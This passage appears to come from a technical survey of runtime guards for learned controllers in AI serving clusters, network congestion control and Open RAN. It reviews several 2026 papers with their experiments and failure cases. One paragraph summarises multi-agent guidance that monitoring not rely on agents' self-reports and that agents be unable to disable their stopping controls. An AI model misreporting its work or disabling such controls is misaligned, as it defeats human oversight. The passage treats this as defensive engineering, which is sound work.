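A guard can instead stay active all the time. In *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, Tsai (2026) built one for AI services, where four separately configured layers determine a customer's quality of service: the cluster's quotas and priorities, the assignment of processors to jobs, the gateway that admits requests, and the scheduler on each machine. Tsai lists eight ways in which settings that are valid in each layer can combine badly. In one, the quota system counts the same processor twice and so rejects a job that would fit. Standard checking tools examine one configuration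 object at a time and miss all eight, while Tsai's own checker detects two.

The guard divides customers into an assured class, whose contracts promise answers by a deadline, and an ordinary class. It works as follows:

1. The gateway determines the customer's class from authenticated credentials, before any learned component handles the request.
2. In every one-second window, the guard admits the first B assured requests, whatever the learned components recommend.
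3. When a machine has room for another request, waiting assured requests go first. The guard does not interrupt requests that are already running.
4. The guard may drop a request that would miss its deadline even with the shortest plausible processing time.

The learned components may recommend admission, class or priority, but in the tests they decided only what happened to the capacity left over.

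Tsai tested this on two V100s, an older type of Nvidia processor, which ran a language model and handled up to four requests at once. A learned admission controller rejected ordinary requests if it predicted they would take too long. Tsai scaled its predictions by four different factors to make them wrong. Without the guard, the service admitted too much work, and 86% to 94% of assured requests missed their 1.82-second deadline. With the guard, none of the 2,880 assured requests in 40 runs was late or rejected.

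Requests within a run are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 2,880 independent requests would provide. For each of the four factors, ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in up to 31% of runs. The protection also made service worse for ordinary customers. In one guarded test, about 98% of the ordinary requests that the service admitted were late.

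Further tests showed which parts of the guard mattered. When the service admitted the same requests but processed them in order of arrival, 71% of the assured ones were late. A hand-written cap on each class protected assured customers as well as the guard did, but a single cap for all requests left 75% of assured requests late or rejected. The protection therefore comes from reserving capacity for each class, an old scheduling technique that uses no predictions and so isn't affected by wrong ones.

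### Conditions for the guarantee

The machines must have enough capacity. Suppose that processing never takes longer than s seconds, that C requests run at once, and that no assured requests are left over from earlier windows. A new assured request waits for a running request to finish, and then takes its turn among at most B assured requests. Its total time is at most

s × (1 + B/C), with B/C rounded up to a whole number.

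With s = 0.66 and B = C = 4, the limit is 1.32 seconds. In the main experiment B was 6, which gives a limit of 1.98 seconds. That is longer than the deadline, so the proof doesn't cover the 40 perfect runs. They succeeded because the assured requests arrived spread out, while the formula assumes the worst case, where they all arrive together. When Tsai reserved 8 requests a second, more than the machine could process, 69% of assured requests were late.

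The interface to the learned components must also be limited so that they can make recommendations about requests but cannot reduce capacity. An agent that decides where models run, or how many requests a machine processes together, could break the guarantee without changing the reservation.

The class label has to be trustworthy too. In Tsai's test of a working gateway connected to simulated machines, five assured requests all met their deadline when the gateway received the right priority labels, and all five missed it when Tsai swapped the labels. The guard avoids this fault by taking the class from the customer's credentials, but it protects the wrong customer if those credentials are wrong.

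Finally, the reservation counts requests, which works only if they are of similar size. In one test, some assured requests were too long to finish on time, and they occupied the machine so much that 62% of all admitted assured requests were late. Counting expected length instead of requests prevented late answers, but only by rejecting 38% of assured requests.

### Why a guard cannot enforce a percentile

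A guard can enforce the rule that every reserved request finishes by its deadline, because it can act on each request and a single late answer breaks the rule permanently. Many contracts instead require that a certain percentage of answers arrive on time, such as 95% within 2 seconds. A guard cannot protect this target by stepping in at a particular request, because no single answer breaks it permanently. If 8 of the first 100 answers are late, the service is at 92%, but it returns to 95% if the next 60 are on time.

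A service can also meet its guaranteed floor every time and still miss a percentile target. Tsai replayed a recording of real, bursty traffic. The guard rejected 24 of the 72 assured requests because they exceeded the reservation, and it completed the rest on time. The service would have broken a contract that required 95% of all assured requests to finish on time. Without the guard, however, 92% of the assured requests were late.

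Operators can only predict a percentile of delay, and prediction is hardest when a service is near full capacity. In simple queueing models, average delay grows in proportion to 1/(1 − load), so it doubles between 90% and 95% load. Tsai built a simulator that checks configurations before deployment and compared it with measurements for 1,320 combinations of configuration and deadline. When the simulator accepted a combination, it was right 96.9% of the time overall, but only 16.7% in disputed cases near full capacity. Assuming longer processing times eliminated the wrong acceptances but also made the simulator reject more configurations that would have worked.

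### Searching for a controller's worst cases

Tsai's guard applies one fixed rule. Other guards need to recognise when a learned agent is about to make a mistake, but ordinary traffic provides few examples of the worst mistakes. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) search for these mistakes deliberately. They tested Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data, and Park, which distributes jobs among servers.

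A search for the lowest performance would mostly find network outages, in which no controller could do well. Hè and colleagues instead look for the scenario e with the largest

regret(e) = performance of the best reference method in e − performance of the learned controller in e.

The reference methods are mostly established hand-written ones. For example, on a fast link that occasionally lost data, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's, a hand-written controller, so Sage's failure was avoidable. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst scenario found, and may be worse, because the search can miss scenarios and better reference methods may exist. A search that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence of safety.

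The successful reference method also shows what the learned controller should have done. From this, the researchers derive short rules that recognise risky states and correct the controller's action by a limited amount. For Sage, a rule raises or lowers the sending rate by a small fixed step. Park had sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although a fast server was idle 98% of the times Park made a decision. The rules for Park detect when a small job arrives while the slow server has a backlog, and limit Park's choice to suitable servers. If no rule applies, the controller acts as before.

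In the scenarios the search found, Sage performed 63.8% worse than the reference on average, compared with 1.7% worse on ordinary traffic. The first set of rules removed about 80% of the gap. After three rounds of searching again and relearning the rules, the worst scenarios the search could find had a gap of 3.8%. Park's gap fell to 2.4% from either 43.5% or 33.5%, since the paper gives both figures. The rules also slightly improved performance on ordinary traffic. Retraining on difficult scenarios worsened it, and in the worst case made Sage's ordinary gap 15 times as large.

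This method protects one controller at a time. The search sets the available bandwidth, data loss and delay, and the controller's actions don't change them. In a layered system they often would. Suppose a rule for Sage raises the sending rate after data loss, because the loss in the search came from a faulty link. If two protected senders share a link and overload it, both lose data, and the same rule could make both send faster. Hè and colleagues leave fairness between several senders to future work.

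### Approvals that expire

A guard that checks a decision once can also be overtaken by events, as happened when a slow program in the AWS outage installed an outdated plan. Belter and Głąbowski propose dependency-aware assurance, in which each approved decision carries the assumptions behind its approval, and the system checks them again when conditions change. They represent a decision as

(action, assumptions, dependencies).

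It is valid at time t only if the network's state at t satisfies the assumptions and the dependencies are still about the same.

In their main example, which uses invented numbers, a radio cell has two carriers, or frequency channels, that can each transmit 100 megabits per second. Demand is 60, so an energy controller proposes switching off carrier X. The assurance layer approves this on the assumptions that demand stays below 80 and that no other controller needs X. Before the switch-off happens, a traffic controller predicts a demand of 150 and requests more capacity. Both assumptions are now false, although the energy controller made no mistake. Because the operator ranks service above energy saving, the assurance layer reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It could also delay or reject the switch-off, or turn the carrier back on if it were already off.

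The assumptions are hard to find because a neural network doesn't list them. Belter and Głąbowski propose combining the operator's rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, estimates of which inputs influenced it, and experience with similar decisions. When this information is incomplete, they suggest that an approval hold only while the relevant conditions stay the same. On a busy network, where conditions change constantly, this rule could invalidate most decisions before they take effect.

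The check must also fit into the control loop. If an xApp acts every 100 milliseconds, takes 60 to decide and needs 25 to apply the decision, 15 milliseconds are left for the check. With 20 controllers there are 190 pairs that could conflict, so the design uses a dependency graph to check only the related ones. If time runs out, it lets the higher-priority action go ahead and rejects the other.

So far this is an architecture and a formal model, not a working system. Nobody has measured how long the checks take or how many harmful decisions they would stop. Some actions, such as moving a running service, are hard to reverse once the assumptions behind them fail.

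### Simulated networks and their errors

Before acting, operators can check for conflicts in a digital twin, a simulation that they keep up to date with data from the live network. Some arbiters already use a twin to choose between conflicting xApp requests, so their choices depend on the twin's accuracy. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the twin becomes inaccurate.

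In their simulation of seven cells, one xApp requests low transmission power to save energy and another requests high power to improve coverage. An arbiter asks the twin to predict the result of 21 settings between the two requests, applies the best and compares the prediction with what happens. It keeps a running average of the errors:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error.

If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops using the twin's choice and returns to the setting that has worked best on the live network so far.

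The researchers then made the twin overestimate the neighbouring cells' power by 10 decibels. An arbiter that always followed the twin fell short of the best setting by 11.19 points, where one point corresponds to 1 megabit per second of throughput. With error monitoring, the shortfall was 0.55 points. Monitoring helped much less when the operator gave more weight to saving energy, because the twin's error happened to move the power in the right direction.

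The arbiter needs time to detect a fault. With a constant error of 2, the average passes the threshold after 2 steps. With an error of 1.1 it takes 7 steps, and an error of 0.9 never triggers the fallback. The arbiter also measures errors only for the setting in use. Suppose the twin's error is 3 for the setting it selects but only 0.2 for the fallback. The average then falls while the fallback is active, so the arbiter returns to the twin's setting and uses it on every third step.

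The test was favourable in other ways. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter time to find a good fallback, and the best setting stayed the same afterwards. The twin and the "live" network were also the same simulator with one number changed, whereas a real twin can leave something out altogether, such as how another vendor's learned agent will respond.

### Testing the combination

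A test of a learned controller also needs a fair comparison. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, retested a well-known learned autoscaler using readings that were 10 seconds old. It beat the simple threshold controller supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. It beat a controller modelled on the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which ignores small errors and waits before removing machines, by 23 units. With fresh readings, the Kubernetes-style controller had the lower cost. Most of the 965-unit advantage came from the simple controller's poor handling of delay. Operators testing a whole system should likewise compare it with the best combination of controllers they could actually run.

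Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, as Tsai did by swapping the labels. For layered systems, useful faults include old readings, a sudden power limit, a burst of traffic and the loss of one controller. The test should continue after the fault ends so that it can reveal metastable failures.

Staged release, in which an operator installs a new controller on a few machines first, limits the damage from a bad one. But it can hide coupling between controllers. Each controller in the earlier pair corrects 0.6 of the same outdated error, so each is stable alone but the two are unstable together. Suppose one already runs on every machine and the operator introduces the other in stages. If the new controller's effect is proportional to its share of the machines, the stages look like this.

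| Share of machines with the new controller | Combined gain | Steps until a disturbance halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 13 |
| 100% | 1.20 | Never, because it grows |

Average performance could look normal at half the machines, just before the system becomes unstable. Recovery time gives a much earlier warning, and an operator can measure it at every stage by deliberately causing a small disturbance.

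Current international guidance on AI agents divides this work between developers and deployers. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and analyse how errors could spread, accumulate or feed back. Deployers should stay within those rules and test the agents together, even if each one has passed its own safety evaluation. Both should plan for failures that affect many agents at once because they share a model or a tool. Monitoring should not rely on the agent's own reports, and an agent should not be able to disable the controls that stop it. These requirements are sensible, but methods for testing groups of agents are still at the research stage, so a company could follow the guidance and still miss a dangerous interaction.

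Who can carry out such tests depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can change every part only in the first kind. The paper discusses only agents built on language models, but Open RAN raises a similar problem. An operator can remove a vendor's xApp but may be unable to inspect or retrain it.

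### When guards conflict

Guards in different layers can interfere with one another, just as learned agents do. Suppose Tsai's guard reserves capacity for assured customers, while a power guard slows the processors to protect the building's power supply. With four requests running at once and a maximum processing time of 0.66 seconds, the machine can sustain a reservation of 6 requests a second. If the power guard doubles the processing time, the machine can sustain only 3. Both guards follow their rules, but the service can no longer meet the original reservation and stay within the power limit.

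Tsai tested a similar loss of capacity by limiting how many requests the machine processed together, which cut throughput by 62%. With the reservation unchanged, only 3 of 120 assured requests finished on time. With a smaller reservation, the guard rejected most requests immediately, but about one in six finished on time. A guard therefore needs current information about the capacity it depends on. Raghavendra and colleagues' virtual-machine controller received power budgets from the layers below for the same reason.

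The operator also has to decide in advance which guard takes priority when two conflict. A limit that protects equipment from damage should usually override a contract, since the contract can't be fulfilled on broken equipment. It is less clear how to rank controllers whose goals are hard to compare, such as those for radio and cloud computing, or what to do when two are equally critical. Belter and Głąbowski leave both questions open.

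A ranking doesn't prevent guards from forming a harmful loop. Automatic protection helped spread the Iberian blackout, and in the AWS outage it removed healthy machines. AWS's planned limit on such removals would in effect be a second guard that restrains the first.

Fallbacks add combinations to test. If each of an AI service's four controllers has a normal mode and a fallback mode, the service has 16 combinations of modes. Most occur only when something has already gone wrong, so ordinary operation provides little evidence about them. Neither Tsai nor Hè and colleagues tested their guard together with a guard in another layer.
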